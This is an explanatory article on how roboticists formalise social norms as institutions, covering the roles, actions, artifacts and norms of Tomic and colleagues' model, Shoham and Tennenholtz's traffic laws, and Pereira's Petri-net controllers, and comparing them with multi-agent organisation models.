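# Encoding social norms as institutions for robots

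## Why robots among people need norms, and what an institution is

In robotics, an institution is a formal description of one kind of social situation, such as a sale or a football match. It lists the roles people can take, their actions, the objects they use and the rules that bind them, without naming any particular robot, person or place. Researchers write these descriptions so that robots can behave acceptably among people, and so that people can check whether they do. The idea of a rule comes mostly from economics and sociology, and the methods for using one come from computer science.

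Suppose a robot needs a new battery and a shop stocks the right one. The robot has a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading from the present situation to one where a given goal holds. Given the goal of having the battery, the planner returns a plan to drive to the shop, pick up the battery and drive out. The plan is valid, and it leaves out paying because that would add steps without bringing the goal any nearer. A programmer could add to the goal that the shop must end up with the money, but the robot might still push past the customer at the counter, or take the battery first and drop the cash on the floor on its way out. A goal describes only how things should end, so the robot also needs a description of the order and manner in which people expect things to be done in a shop.

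Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, the central paper in this line of work, describe the same errand done properly. A robot called Roby goes to the clerk, Sally, agrees with her on a battery and a price, hands over cash, receives the battery and rolls out. (The paper exists in two versions. Roby belongs to what seems to be the later one; in the other, the buyer is a small humanoid robot, Nao.)

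A few social norms separate Roby from the thief. A social norm is an expectation that a group shares about what someone in a given position should or should not do. For example, a buyer should pay, and a seller who has the money should hand over the goods. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, define an agent simply as something that has a state and performs actions that change it, so Roby and Sally are both agents. A state is a snapshot of whatever matters, such as where Roby stands, what it holds and who has the cash. A plan is a series of actions worked out in advance. A policy gives an action for every state the agent might be in, so Roby would still have an action to take if Sally were at lunch. A norm rules out some plans entirely and, in certain states, some of the actions a policy could otherwise include.

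Norms also make other people's behaviour easier to predict, which may matter to a robot as much as avoiding trouble. Roby can hand over its cash because Sally is expected to give it a battery in return. Conversely, Tomic and colleagues point out that people struggle to understand the intentions of someone who ignores the norms, and may judge the behaviour odd, uncanny or unlawful.

### What economists and roboticists mean by the word

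A norm such as "pay first" makes little sense without a buyer, a seller, goods and some idea of what money is. Social scientists use the word "institution" for a set of norms together with the roles, objects and ideas they depend on. Roboticists took their definitions of institutions mainly from two economic traditions. The economic historian Douglass North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, calls them "the rules of the game in a society" and, more formally, constraints that people devise to shape their dealings with one another. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, defines them in *Understanding Institutional Diversity* as the prescriptions people use to organise repeated and structured interaction. Tomic and colleagues cite both, and take from Ostrom the idea that institutions regulate social action by defining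 and upholding norms.

A third reading treats institutions as tools of coordination. Silva and Lima (2007), in *Institutional Robotics*, start from the notion of a coordination artefact, which is something made so that agents' actions will fit together. At a roundabout, for example, the kerb forces drivers to slow down and go round, and a traffic rule sets the direction. Some coordination artefacts, such as the convention of driving on the right, have no physical part. Where an artefact has both physical and social parts, either can be removed without the other. A state can knock down a wall and keep the border, or abolish the border and leave the wall as an obstacle. Silva, Pereira and Lima (2015), in *Institutional Robotics Institutions for Social Robots*, extend the idea to places that many robots and many people share over long periods.

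The third reading brings out that institutions enable actions as well as constrain them, which the word "constraint" hides. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2006) makes this point in *What Are Institutions?*. The rules of a language, for example, let people talk. Similarly, Roby can hand Sally a piece of paper without any institution, but this "counts as" paying, in the philosopher John Searle's phrase, only within the institution of a sale. A list of prohibitions alone would keep Roby from stealing the battery but give it no way to buy one.

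Groups often settle into workable habits unaided, but Silva and Lima use simulated games drawn from experimental economics to show why designed institutions might still be useful. In the first game, isolated players each choose one of 16 colours and earn more when more of the others choose the same one. They quickly converge on one colour. In the second, the colours also differ in value, with colour 16 worth sixteen times colour 1, but the players do not know this. The group tends to settle on whichever colour gains an early lead, and a player who knows of a better one gains nothing by switching alone. In the third, players put money in an envelope and announce an amount. The pooled money is multiplied and paid out in proportion to the announcements, so contributions drift towards zero while announcements stay near the maximum, and soon there is nothing left to share. The simulated populations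 are small, and Silva and Lima appropriately conclude only that order does not always emerge from individual decisions, so deliberate devices could be useful. This does not establish that any particular device would help.

### Organisations, laws and habits

Three related ideas are easy to confuse with institutions. The first is the organisation. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) separates institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations, which are the players and include firms, churches, universities and athletic clubs. On this view, the hardware store where Sally works is an organisation, and buying and selling is the institution it takes part in. Hodgson disagrees and counts firms as institutions too, because they have internal systems of rules. The robotics work mostly follows North, because its description of a sale is meant to fit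 any shop.

Institutions include more than laws. North's constraints include formal ones, such as statutes and constitutions, and informal ones, such as conventions and codes of conduct, and the ways people enforce both. No statute tells customers to queue at Sally's counter, yet a robot that jumps the queue has broken a rule of the place. Some laws also never become part of an institution. Hodgson holds that a widely ignored law is not a social rule, because nobody's conduct or expectations depend on it. An example would be a speed limit that every driver on a road disregards. A robot car that learned that road's norms only from the statute book would get them wrong.

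A habit is a disposition to repeat what one has done before in similar circumstances. A customer who always starts with the left-hand aisle has a habit, and nobody objects if she starts on the right tomorrow. According to Hodgson, a habit becomes a rule when it carries some "ought", is prevalent in a group, and can in principle be put into words, so that people can identify a breach. The last condition suits robotics, because roboticists can only encode what somebody can state. But Hodgson also thinks that rules work because they rest on shared habits and on tacit knowledge that nobody can fully articulate. Roby has only what someone wrote down, so it lacks the habits and tacit knowledge that Sally brings to the counter.

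The robotics version, at least in its best-known form, also leaves out enforcement. Tomic and colleagues set sanctions aside because, they argue, the importance of sanctions for robots is unclear. This departs from North, who counts enforcement as one of an institution's three components.

### How a rule can replace a negotiation

The clearest demonstration that rules help robots concerns traffic and predates all of this robotics work. Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind a Stanford plan to fill a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could keep the robots from colliding by controlling them all, but would have to foresee every interaction and revise the programs whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, the robots could resolve each conflict as it arose, by messaging each other or appealing to a central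 controller. With many robots, they would have to negotiate at nearly every step, or the controller would be swamped with requests.

Their alternative is a social law, a restriction that all the programmers accept beforehand. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on, and the robots don't have to send messages.

To show what this approach can achieve, they worked out traffic laws for an idealised grid of *n* by *n* positions with *m* robots on it. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring position or stays put, and two robots in the same position have collided. The first law works for robots without sensors. Every robot must keep moving along the same fixed circuit, which snakes through every position. Because they all advance together, they never collide. A robot can reach any goal this way, but the trip can take a number of steps proportional to *n*². On a grid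 of 100 by 100, it may have to travel 9,999 steps to reach the position just behind it.

The second law assumes that a robot can detect others one position away, and that there are few robots relative to the width of the grid. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the fine one:

- Odd rows run right and even rows left; odd columns run down and even columns up.
- At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and in a tie the one travelling along a column has priority.
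- A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its goal.
- Inside the block it follows a prescribed pattern of waiting and moving, which keeps any two robots there apart.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this law prevents collisions and that a goal which would take a lone robot *t* time units takes at most *t* + 2*n* + o(*n*), where o(*n*) is a term that becomes negligible relative to *n* as the grid grows. A goal about *n* steps away can therefore take up to about three times as long as it would for a lone robot. If the goal is reasonably distant, the robot uses almost no extra energy, because it can switch its engine off while it waits. Each robot still chooses its own destinations and the order in which to visit them under the law.

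The second half of their paper generalises the idea. A constraint is a pair (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ describes the states in which the law prohibits it. A social law is a set of such pairs, with at most one for each action. A "legal plan" assigns an action to every state and never assigns *a* where φ holds, so it is a policy in the sense given above. The law also affects predictions of what an action will do. With no information about other drivers, turning left at a junction could lead to a completed turn or a crash. With traffic rules in force, a crash is no longer a possible outcome. A stricter law therefore makes actions more predictable but permits fewer of them, and the designer has to balance the two effects. Finding a good law automatically is hard in general (the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly), although a designer need only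 do it once for a given system.

All of these guarantees hold only if everybody obeys the rules. That is a reasonable assumption for a fleet whose programmers have agreed on the rules, but not for a shop, where customers don't know the robots' traffic law. If even one person walks the wrong way down a one-way aisle, the proof no longer applies.

### Rules in the code and rules beside it

Suppose a programmer wants Roby to pay before it takes the goods. The direct way is to write a routine in which Roby goes to the counter, hands over the cash, waits, and takes the battery. This works, and may well be sensible for one robot in one shop, but the norm then exists only as the order of steps in a program. The routine doesn't specify what Sally should do, so it can't be used to judge whether she kept her side of the bargain. A second robot with a different arm needs its own routine, and so does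 a restaurant, where people eat before they pay.

The other way is to state the norm on its own: the buyer pays before receiving the goods. A separate mapping records that Roby is the buyer, that its "give" behaviour serves as paying, and that the battery is the goods. Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws sit somewhere between the two. The law exists as a text outside any robot, so a new robot can join without anyone changing the others' programs. But each programmer still writes the law into the robot by hand, so a change in the law means changing every program. Silva and Lima go further and make it a principle that institutions are generic, not designed for any specific set of robots. (Later work in their tradition built institutions as controllers that run inside each robot.) Tomic and colleagues add that a manufacturer would be unwise to build a robot around one institution's norms, because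 that would limit where people could use it.

The separation also creates work, because a robot cannot directly execute a norm like "the buyer pays before the buyer receives the goods." Someone has to supply the mapping to physical actions and define "before" in terms of things a robot can measure. Tomic and colleagues complain that earlier formal models of norms, most of them made for software agents, often skipped this work and stayed disconnected from physical execution.

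People who favour stating norms separately expect several benefits. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* claims the first three below outright. None of these benefits follows from the definitions alone, and each could fail for a different reason.

- Reuse across settings. The same football institution should serve children in a meadow and robots on a pitch. The saving is small if each new setting takes as much work to map as it would have taken to program.
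- Mixed groups of people and robots. "Seller" says nothing about who fills the position, so a person or a machine can. Whether the person knows the rules and keeps to them is another matter.
- Checkable behaviour. Given an explicit norm, a program can compare it with a record of what happened and report a breach. The verdict is only as good as the record, and somebody's sensors have to notice that a banknote changed hands.
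- Transfer of learned behaviour. A robot that has learned to be a buyer with one set of objects should need less training with another. Tomic and colleagues do not claim this in the 2018 paper, and it needs evidence from robots that actually learn.
- Norms that people can change without reprogramming. Replace "pay before" with "pay after" and Roby should be able to eat out, or at least to dine with someone who does. This works only as far as the robot already has the behaviours that the new norm calls for.

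## Institutions as controllers inside each robot

The first attempt to give robots institutions put the rules inside the robots. Silva and Lima proposed it in 2007 as a 24-point programme called Institutional Robotics, without a working system. José Pereira, a doctoral student in Lisbon and Lausanne, then turned part of the programme into controllers for small wheeled robots. A controller is the software that decides from moment to moment what a robot does.

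"Institution" has a broader meaning here than a formal description of a sale. *Formalization, Implementation, and Modeling of Institutional Controllers for Distributed Robotic Systems*, by Pereira, Silva and colleagues, repeats the definition that Silva, Ventura and Lima gave in 2008. Institutions are "cumulative sets of persistent artificial modifications" to the environment, or to the internal mechanisms of some of the agents, that are "thought to be functional to the collective order". Examples are the kerb of a roundabout, which changes the environment, and a rule in a robot's program, which changes its internal mechanisms. Pereira and his colleagues concede that the definition is too abstract to use directly in an experiment, since it doesn't specify what a programmer should write.

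### The case against swarms and markets

Swarm robotics was already one of two popular ways of coordinating many robots. Each robot follows a few simple rules about its immediate surroundings, and the designer relies on useful group behaviour emerging from them. Silva and Lima accepted emergence but thought it insufficient, partly because of their colour and contribution games. They also wanted robots to be able to deal with each other indirectly, without meeting or even knowing of each other, as people do when they use money. Pereira (2013), in *Advancing Social Interactions Among Robots*, adds that robots in a swarm typically share one goal, so swarm methods may not suit robots with different goals.

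The other approach was the market. Robots bid for tasks in auctions, each trying to maximise its own profit, and the designer assumes that this will benefit the team. Pereira objects that almost all of this work concerns who does which task and leaves out matters such as joint decisions. He also doubts that pursuing individual profit benefits the team. As part of his evidence, he cites experiments with simulated traders in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. The traders submitted random bids under a few simple constraints and still reached efficient outcomes. Pereira concludes that the institution can matter more than the intelligence of the individuals. That seems right, but the institution in this case is an auction, so the result appears to favour markets.

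### Petri nets

Pereira represents institutions as Petri nets, a kind of diagram that Carl Adam Petri introduced in the 1960s. A net has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as bars. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. Places can hold tokens, drawn as dots. The distribution of tokens over the places is called the marking, and it is the state of the net.

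A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds enough tokens. Firing removes tokens from those places and adds tokens to the places that the transition's own arrows lead to. If *x*(*p*) is the number of tokens in place *p*, and *w* is the number of tokens an arrow carries, then after transition *t* fires the new number is

*x*′(*p*) = *x*(*p*) − *w*(*p*, *t*) + *w*(*t*, *p*).

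Every arrow in Pereira's controllers carries one token. A transition with one arrow in and two arrows out therefore turns one token into two, which lets two activities run at the same time.

Pereira attaches an action to each place in a net and a condition that sensors can check to each transition, so that a robot can run the net. His smallest example has two places, "move forward" and "random turn". The token starts in "move forward", so the robot drives. When the sensors detect an obstacle, a transition moves the token to "random turn" and the robot turns. When the turn ends, another transition moves the token back. At every time step, the robot fires transitions until no more can fire, then carries out the actions of the places that hold tokens.

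He also requires each net to be "safe" and "live". In a safe net, no place ever holds more than one token. He requires this because two tokens on "turn" would mean nothing. In a live net, every transition can eventually fire again, whatever has happened so far, so the robot never gets stuck.

A finite-state machine, which is always in exactly one of a list of states, could handle the obstacle example just as well. It becomes awkward when several institutions can be on or off independently. Ten institutions have 1,024 possible on/off combinations, and a state machine may need a state for each. A Petri net needs only an "on" place and an "off" place for each institution, or 20 places in total.

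### Putting a controller together

Pereira separates what a robot does for itself from what it does because of others. The first is its individual behaviour, such as driving around without hitting things. Each institution is a further net, with a condition that starts it, a condition that ends it, and a label that says what may run alongside it:

- AllowAll: everything else may continue.
- StopInd: the individual behaviour must pause.
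- StopInst: all other institutions must pause.
- StopAll: everything else must pause.

For example, suppose robots are mapping a building where people work. Mapping is the individual behaviour. An institution that slows the robots down near people would have the label AllowAll, and an emergency institution that sends them in a line to a safe area would have StopAll. No label refers to another institution, so a designer can add or remove an institution without editing the rest. However, an institution can't pause just one of the others. The designer also has to check that actions running together are compatible, for example when the mapping net and the slow-down net both drive the wheels.

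An algorithm then joins the nets into what Pereira calls an institutional agent controller. The algorithm adds a second layer of places that record which nets are running. A net's own transitions can fire only while its "running" place holds a token. Pereira proves that the combined net is safe and live if its parts are.

In his test task, a group of robots must stay in radio contact, and each robot knows only how many others it is connected to. If a robot loses a connection and has fewer than a threshold α left, an institution called StopInd makes it turn 180 degrees and drive a short way back. The upper layer for this one institution has four places, and the table shows the tokens in each.

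| What happens | Behaviour running | Behaviour paused | Institution idle | Institution active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives forward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It loses a connection and has fewer than α left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A control transition pauses the behaviour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot finishes its turn and short drive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A control transition restarts the behaviour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

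The first two firings happen within one time step, before the robot acts, so it never tries to drive on and turn back at the same time. While the behaviour is paused, its own tokens stay where they are, so a robot that was halfway round an obstacle goes back to avoiding it when the behaviour resumes.

### Forty robots in radio contact

The full controller for this task has a second institution, also labelled StopInd, which makes a robot turn in a random direction when it recovers a connection. Other researchers had already solved the task with a three-state machine. Pereira and colleagues compared the two controllers in simulation, running each 100 times with 40 robots in an unbounded space for 10,000 seconds. They set α to 15 and discarded the first 2,000 seconds of each run. The two controllers produced very similar numbers of robots at each level of connection, as intended. The institutions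 therefore did not improve performance, and Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the state machine is simpler.

In *Social-Aware Coordination of Multi-Robot Systems Based on Institutions*, Pereira, Silva and colleagues then ran tests on real robots. They used e-pucks, which are wheeled robots 7 cm across, with radios set to reach roughly 0.7 m. The robots started close together in the middle of a walled 3 by 3 metre arena and ran for 30 minutes. The team did ten runs with 20 robots (α = 8) and five with 40 robots (α = 16), and compared them with 100 simulated runs for each group size. The simulation now included radio noise.

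If the controller works, more robots should have about α connections than any other number, because robots below the threshold turn back and robots above it wander off. An overhead camera counted each robot's neighbours within 0.7 m, and these counts closely matched the simulation. The robots' own counts were messier, with a second peak at four connections when there were 40 robots. The paper's explanation is uneven radio coverage and crowding, since a robot in the larger group tended to lose four or five connections at a time.

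The group as a whole also drifted away from the centre of the arena. With 20 robots it drifted as the simulation predicted, but with 40 the drift grew twice as fast. The paper suggests that this is because e-pucks have translucent bodies, so the robots sometimes failed to detect each other and collided.

The experiment shows that a controller composed from institutions runs on cheap hardware with unreliable radios. But it is weak evidence that institutions help, because the real robots never ran the older controller or any other alternative. The measures also don't directly record whether the group ever split in two, and the walls limited how far a stray robot could go.

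Pereira and colleagues also used the nets to predict how robots divide their time between driving, turning back and avoiding obstacles. They gave the transitions random delays and calculated the long-run probability of each activity. The predictions matched the simulation almost perfectly, which is expected because the delays were estimated from the same simulation.

### Traffic regulators in a corridor

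In a second study, robots took on something closer to a social role. They must carry imaginary loads from one room to another through a corridor one robot wide. When two robots meet head-on in the corridor, they become traffic regulators. Each goes back to its own end, and they let traffic through in one direction at a time. A robot that hears "stop" halts and repeats the message to those behind it, so a queue forms. If another robot blocks a regulator's way out of the corridor, the blocking robot takes over the role. After traffic has changed direction a set number of times, both regulators return to carrying loads.

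The alternative, self-organised version has no roles. A robot that meets another in the corridor waits for a time proportional to how long it has been inside, then turns back unless the other has already done so. Pereira compared the two versions using teams of 7, 15 and 20 robots and corridors of 50, 100 and 200 cm, and ran each version 30 times for 15 minutes in each combination.

With seven robots, the self-organised team always delivered more than the team with regulators. Two regulators make up over a quarter of a team that size, and the other robots soon formed a line that avoided further conflicts anyway. With 15 or 20 robots, the teams did not differ significantly in the shortest corridor, but the team with regulators delivered more in the two longer ones. Pereira and colleagues also report that its results varied less from run to run. Regulation therefore seems to help once there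 is enough traffic to regulate, which is plausible and more informative than if the team with regulators had won in every condition.

However, the study provides only limited evidence about institutions. It was done only in simulation, because the real e-pucks couldn't use their camera and short-range messaging together. The main experiments used finite-state machines. Pereira wrote the Petri-net version later and reports that it gave similar results. A central program assigned the roles and timed the changes of direction, although he argues that the robots could have done this themselves. Most importantly, the robots with regulators could send messages but the self-organised ones could not. According to the paper, even basic local communication might have improved the self-organised robots' performance. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of roles from the benefit of communication.

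Pereira suggests that a team could protect itself from a malicious robot by refusing to accept it in a role. But in the controller he describes, a robot recognises a regulator simply by receiving a "stop" message, so it would presumably obey any machine that could send one.

In a third study, also simulated, robots assemble pieces from components and spend energy as they work. They get energy back only when the team completes a piece, so a robot's own interest can conflict with the group's. Pereira reports that institutions improved both the team's efficiency and its ability to keep its members running. This study comes closest to Silva and Lima's contribution game.

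### Can robots change their own institutions?

Silva and Lima wanted robots to govern themselves. In their programme, robots can jointly decide to set up, amend or abandon institutions, and can try out alternatives in thought experiments before proposing them. An institution can also change gradually, through small departures that nobody opposes, and it disappears when robots are no longer linked to it.

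Petri nets make part of this feasible. A net refers to actions by number, and each robot looks the numbers up in a table of its own routines. Robots could therefore send each other a revised institution while running, as long as they already had routines for its actions. Standard methods can check whether the new net is safe and live.

The robots can't check whether a reform is a good idea, because they would need to know what the institution is for. The 2008 work allowed for this by describing an institution by its identity, rationale, modifiers, network, procedures for institutional building, and history. Pereira's executable version keeps only the net, the two conditions and the label. He had good reason to simplify, since the older description couldn't run on a robot, but he removed the parts a robot would need to judge a reform.

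Pereira built something much more modest. When traffic in the corridor changes direction, the regulators hold all the robots back for a while so that the corridor can empty. The right interval depends on the corridor's length. In a modified version of the task, the length changes, and the robots estimate the interval and agree on a value. Pereira calls this a first step towards institutions that adapt on their own. The robots seem to be adjusting a timer inside an institution that a person designed, which is useful but far from deciding whether to have traffic regulators at all.

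It is also unclear whether people would want robots to be able to change the norms they follow. Pereira and colleagues discuss a hospital as a future application, where the norms come from ethics regulations and the staff of a children's ward. Robots there should presumably not be able to amend those norms by a vote.

### No plans and no separate norms

An institutional agent controller reacts to its sensor readings. It has no goal to search towards, so it can't work out that a robot should fetch a child from her bedroom before lessons start. Pereira and colleagues recognise this limitation, pointing out that a planner needs to know who will carry out a behaviour, where and when, and that the inner workings of a Petri net are of little use for that.

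The controller also contains no norm that anyone could read separately from the behaviour. The robots in the radio experiment have instructions to turn round, but the nets contain no rule that a robot ought to stay in contact. If one drove off, an observer with only the nets could tell that it had departed from its program, but not which expectation it had violated. The four labels don't express norms either. They only schedule which programs run together, although Pereira calls them "deontic operators", a term from the logic of obligation and permission.

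This matters most when people are involved. In the corridor, directing traffic and obeying the regulator are two separate institutions, each a program that a robot runs. A person in the same corridor runs neither program, and the controller doesn't specify what she should do or what she may expect. None of the three studies included people. Pereira and colleagues describe the idea that institutions will help robots and humans coordinate as an intuition, to be tested in a hospital project.

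For planning, they instead propose defining an institution as an activity, a place, physical artefacts, roles and norms. School time, for instance, happens in the school room, which has a whiteboard and needs a teacher. A norm might require robots to signal from outside a bedroom, rather than enter, while a staff member is examining a child there. This definition is close to the model of roles, actions, artefacts and norms that Tomic and colleagues later developed. But its norms only express the desired relations between robots and humans, and it includes no rule for deciding whether a robot has kept one.

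## The abstract institution: roles, actions, artifacts and norms

Unlike Pereira, Tomic and colleagues write norms down separately from any robot's program. They define an institution as a tuple, or ordered list, of four sets:

*I* = ⟨*Arts*, *Roles*, *Acts*, *Norms*⟩

In the football example, the artifacts (*Arts*) are a ball, a field and two goals. The roles include goalkeeper, player, referee and audience, and the actions (*Acts*) include attacking, defending and scoring. These are all just names, and the tuple contains nothing about what a goalkeeper is except the norms that mention one.

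### What a norm looks like

A norm has the form *q*(*stm*₁, …, *stm*ₙ), where *q* is a qualifier, such as "must" or "before", and each *stm* is a statement made of three parts:

*stm* ∈ *Roles* × *Acts* × (*Arts* ∪ *Roles*)

A statement is a triple of a role, an action, and either an artifact or another role. Both (buyer, pay, money) and (buyer, pay, seller) are triples, but a triple has only one slot for an object, so it cannot express that the buyer pays money to the seller. Giving, selling and lending all involve a giver, a thing and a recipient, so a designer has to leave one out.

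An obligation norm applies its qualifier to a single triple and requires someone to perform the action. For example, must((goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal)) obliges a goalkeeper to defend the goal. A modal norm concerns where, when or how people act. It may take one triple, as in inside((player, plays, footballField)), or relate several, as in before((buyer, pays, money), (seller, gives, goods)).

A cardinality norm sets the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role. It is a function, card: *Roles* → ℕ × ℕ, so card(referee) = (1, 1) means exactly one referee. Because it contains no triple, Tomic and colleagues add it to the set of norms separately. Their example, one goalkeeper per team, is awkward to write because the institution has no teams. A designer could require two goalkeepers per match, but both might play for the same side. Every role, even the audience, also needs a definite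 maximum.

Prohibitions are hard to place among these kinds. Tomic and colleagues discuss mustNot((referee, play, footballField)) alongside modal norms in the earlier version of the paper and alongside obligations in the later one. The choice matters because an agent qualifies for a role only if it can do what the role's obligation norms require. If "must not play" counted as an obligation, a robot that couldn't play football wouldn't qualify as a referee.

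The definition is also easy to break by accident. *Towards Institutions for Mixed Human-Robot Societies* (Tomic, Wasik and colleagues, 2018) uses it, without cardinality norms, to describe a leader who guides visitors to a room while followers keep the group together. The institution has two actions, Guide and AssistGuidance, but one of its norms, keep_distance((Visitor, Follow, Leader)), uses Follow, which is not in the set of actions. This slip does little harm in a short paper, and a simple program could catch it. The missing cardinality norm matters more, because nothing limits the group to one leader.

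### A sale written out in full

The trading institution is the main worked example. It has two roles (Buyer and Seller), four actions (Pay, ReceiveGoods, ReceivePayment and GiveGoods) and two artifacts (Goods and PayForm, a form of payment). Both versions of the paper contain the same norms, and the numbers below come from the later one.

| Norm | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | must((Buyer, Pay, PayForm)) | The buyer must pay. |
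| N2 | must((Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods)) | The buyer must receive the goods. |
| N3 | must((Seller, ReceivePayment, PayForm)) | The seller must receive the payment. |
| N4 | must((Seller, GiveGoods, Goods)) | The seller must give the goods. |
| N5 | use((Buyer, Pay, PayForm)) | When paying, the buyer uses the form of payment. |
| N6 | use((Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods)) | What the buyer receives is the goods. |
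| N7 | use((Seller, ReceivePayment, PayForm)) | What the seller receives is the form of payment. |
| N8 | use((Seller, GiveGoods, Goods)) | What the seller gives is the goods. |
| N9 | before((Buyer, Pay, PayForm), (Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods)) | The buyer pays before receiving the goods. |
| Cardinality | card(Buyer) = (1, 1), card(Seller) = (1, 1) | There is exactly one buyer and one seller. |

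With two roles, four actions and four possible objects, the definition allows 32 different triples, but the norms use only four. N1 to N4 require the four actions to happen. N5 to N8 apply a different qualifier to the same triples and specify which object each action involves.

Read literally, the norms require less than a real sale does. Roby and Sally agreed on a battery and a price, but the institution has no action for agreeing and no price, so Roby could pay one coin for the battery without breaking a norm. N9 relates two of the buyer's actions, so Sally may put the battery on the counter before Roby pays, as long as he leaves it there until he has paid. No norm connects the payment Sally receives with the one Roby made. A designer could add norms for some of this, but the price is harder to add because it relates two objects and a triple can contain only one.

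The norms are also stricter in one way than those of a real sale. If Sally has no batteries and Roby leaves with his cash, all four obligations go unmet, although most people would say that no sale took place and nobody did anything wrong.

### Earlier models for software agents

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act independently and deal with one another, had long separated roles from the agents who fill them. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, present a model called MOISE+ and also illustrate it with football. A MOISE+ description has three parts:

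- The structural part contains roles and groups. A team has one defence group, one attack group, one leader and one or two coaches. Roles can inherit from each other, so a coach with authority over players also has authority over attackers. One agent may hold two roles only if the designer has declared them compatible.
- The functional part is a tree of goals. To score, the team gets the ball to midfield, then to the attacking field, then kicks it at the opponent's goal. The designer bundles goals into "missions" that agents commit to, and can attach a success rate to a plan.
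- The deontic part links roles to missions through obligations and permissions. The formula obl(*role*, *mission*, *time*) obliges an agent in the role to commit to the mission during certain periods, such as Sundays from 14:00 to 16:00, and per(*role*, *mission*, *time*) permits it to.

The goalkeeper, for instance, has permission to launch the scoring plan, and once it does, the midfielders and attackers must take up their missions. Tomic and colleagues' model can't express this because it has no permissions, shared plans, groups or authority. A designer could write must((player, obey, coach)), but the model would give "obey" no meaning beyond its name.

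On the other hand, MOISE+ has no artifacts. The ball appears only in the wording of goals, such as "a middle has the ball". Obligations concern missions, so a designer can require someone to use a certain object or stand in a certain place only by writing this into the description of a goal. MOISE+ can specify order only between the steps of a plan. "Pay before you take the goods" could be a step in a plan for shopping, but it couldn't bind a customer who has a different plan.

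Hübner and colleagues consider their agents autonomous and leave open whether they will comply with the norms. A separate chapter by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier describes S-Moise+, a software framework that ensures that agents running on it follow the constraints. In their earlier version, Tomic and colleagues object that agents cannot violate norms in these frameworks. This objection seems fair for S-Moise+ but too strong for the model itself. In slides from 2009, in *Organisational Programming*, Hübner mentions both regimentation, which makes a breach impossible, and enforcement, which deals with breaches.

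*A Model for Organizational Interaction* (Dignum, 2004) presents OperA, a framework that connects each agent to its role through a "social contract". This connection depends on factors such as the agent's capabilities and plans, so a contract can concern a particular agent, whereas in Tomic and colleagues' model everyone who fills a role has the same norms. *A Model of Almost Everything* (Dignum, Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum, 2004) presents a related framework, OMNI, which also includes ontologies, or formal definitions of the terms that agents use. The trading institution has no such definition of "goods". OperettA, a graphical editor for OperA, helps designers keep their institutions well formed and would presumably have caught the stray Follow action.

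*OperA/ALIVE/OperettA*, by Aldewereld, Álvarez-Napagao and colleagues, says that a model of an organisation can't assume its actors will always behave as the design requires. The trading institution adds artifacts. The earlier version of the robotics paper credits another framework, Agents and Artifacts, as one of the first to include them. Artifacts matter more to a robot than to most software, because a robot has to pick up the right object.

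By contrast, Tomic and colleagues describe ISLANDER as a tool for designing electronic institutions in which agents cannot violate norms. It verifies that the system keeps to the institution's definition and doesn't get stuck. The tuple of four sets has no such check. A designer could require two actions and demand that each come before the other, and the result would still count as an institution under the definition, even though nobody could comply with it.

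Ruling out breaches makes sense in software, where a platform can refuse to pass on a forbidden message, but a shop has no such platform to stop a customer from taking the battery. If Sally runs off with the money in the trading institution, she breaks N4, and a model in which norms always hold cannot describe what she did.

### The grammar of institutional statements

Social scientists have their own format for writing norms down. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* divides institutional statements into components so that researchers can sort the rules, norms and shared strategies that structure people's behaviour. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz's *The Institutional Grammar* dates the format to 1995. It began with five components, and later researchers added the direct and indirect objects. The table applies the format to an invented sentence: "While the shop is open, a buyer must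 hand the seller cash, or else the seller may ban the buyer."

| Component of the grammar | In the example | Place in a norm of the trading institution |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (who) | a buyer | role |
| Deontic (must, must not, may) | must | qualifier |
| Aim (the action) | hand | action |
| Direct object | cash | artifact |
| Indirect object | the seller | none, if "cash" fills the slot |
| Conditions | while the shop is open | none |
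| Or else | the seller may ban the buyer | none |

In the grammar, a statement with all five original components is a rule. A statement without the "or else" is a norm, and one that also lacks the deontic is a shared strategy, something people do although nobody has said they ought to. N1 to N4 are therefore norms. N5 to N9 look more like shared strategies, since "use" and "before" appear where "must" would go. Tomic and colleagues clearly intend them to be binding, because a sale complies only if it satisfies every norm. But the same slot holds both the deontic and the relation, so a designer can't distinguish "the buyer must use cash" from "the buyer may use cash".

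The grammar has the opposite weakness of being too loose for a robot, because its conditions can be any phrase that a human analyst understands. It also handles statements one at a time. In the trading institution, by contrast, N4 and N9 refer to the same Goods, a formal relation between two triples gives the order of two actions, and the number of buyers is specified separately. The grammar does allow for breaches, since an "or else" would be pointless if everyone complied.

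### Four hard cases

The format handles "the buyer must pay" well, but other everyday norms, such as permissions, are harder to fit in. Tomic and colleagues give an example of a permission before they define anything: "a goalkeeper can handle the ball while in the penalty area". The earlier version also lists permissions among the things that institutions attach to roles. Neither version defines a qualifier for them. One could be written in the right form, as may((goalkeeper, handle, ball)), but a norm in this model works by excluding some courses of events, and a permission on its own excludes nothing. It matters only as an exception to a prohibition, and the model has no way for one norm to override another.

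A designer can work around this by rewriting the permission as restrictions. One norm, mustNot((outfieldPlayer, handle, ball)), bans outfield players from handling the ball, and another, inside((goalkeeper, handle, penaltyArea)), restricts the goalkeeper's handling to the penalty area. This requires an extra role, and the goalkeeper's norm leaves out the ball because the penalty area takes its slot.

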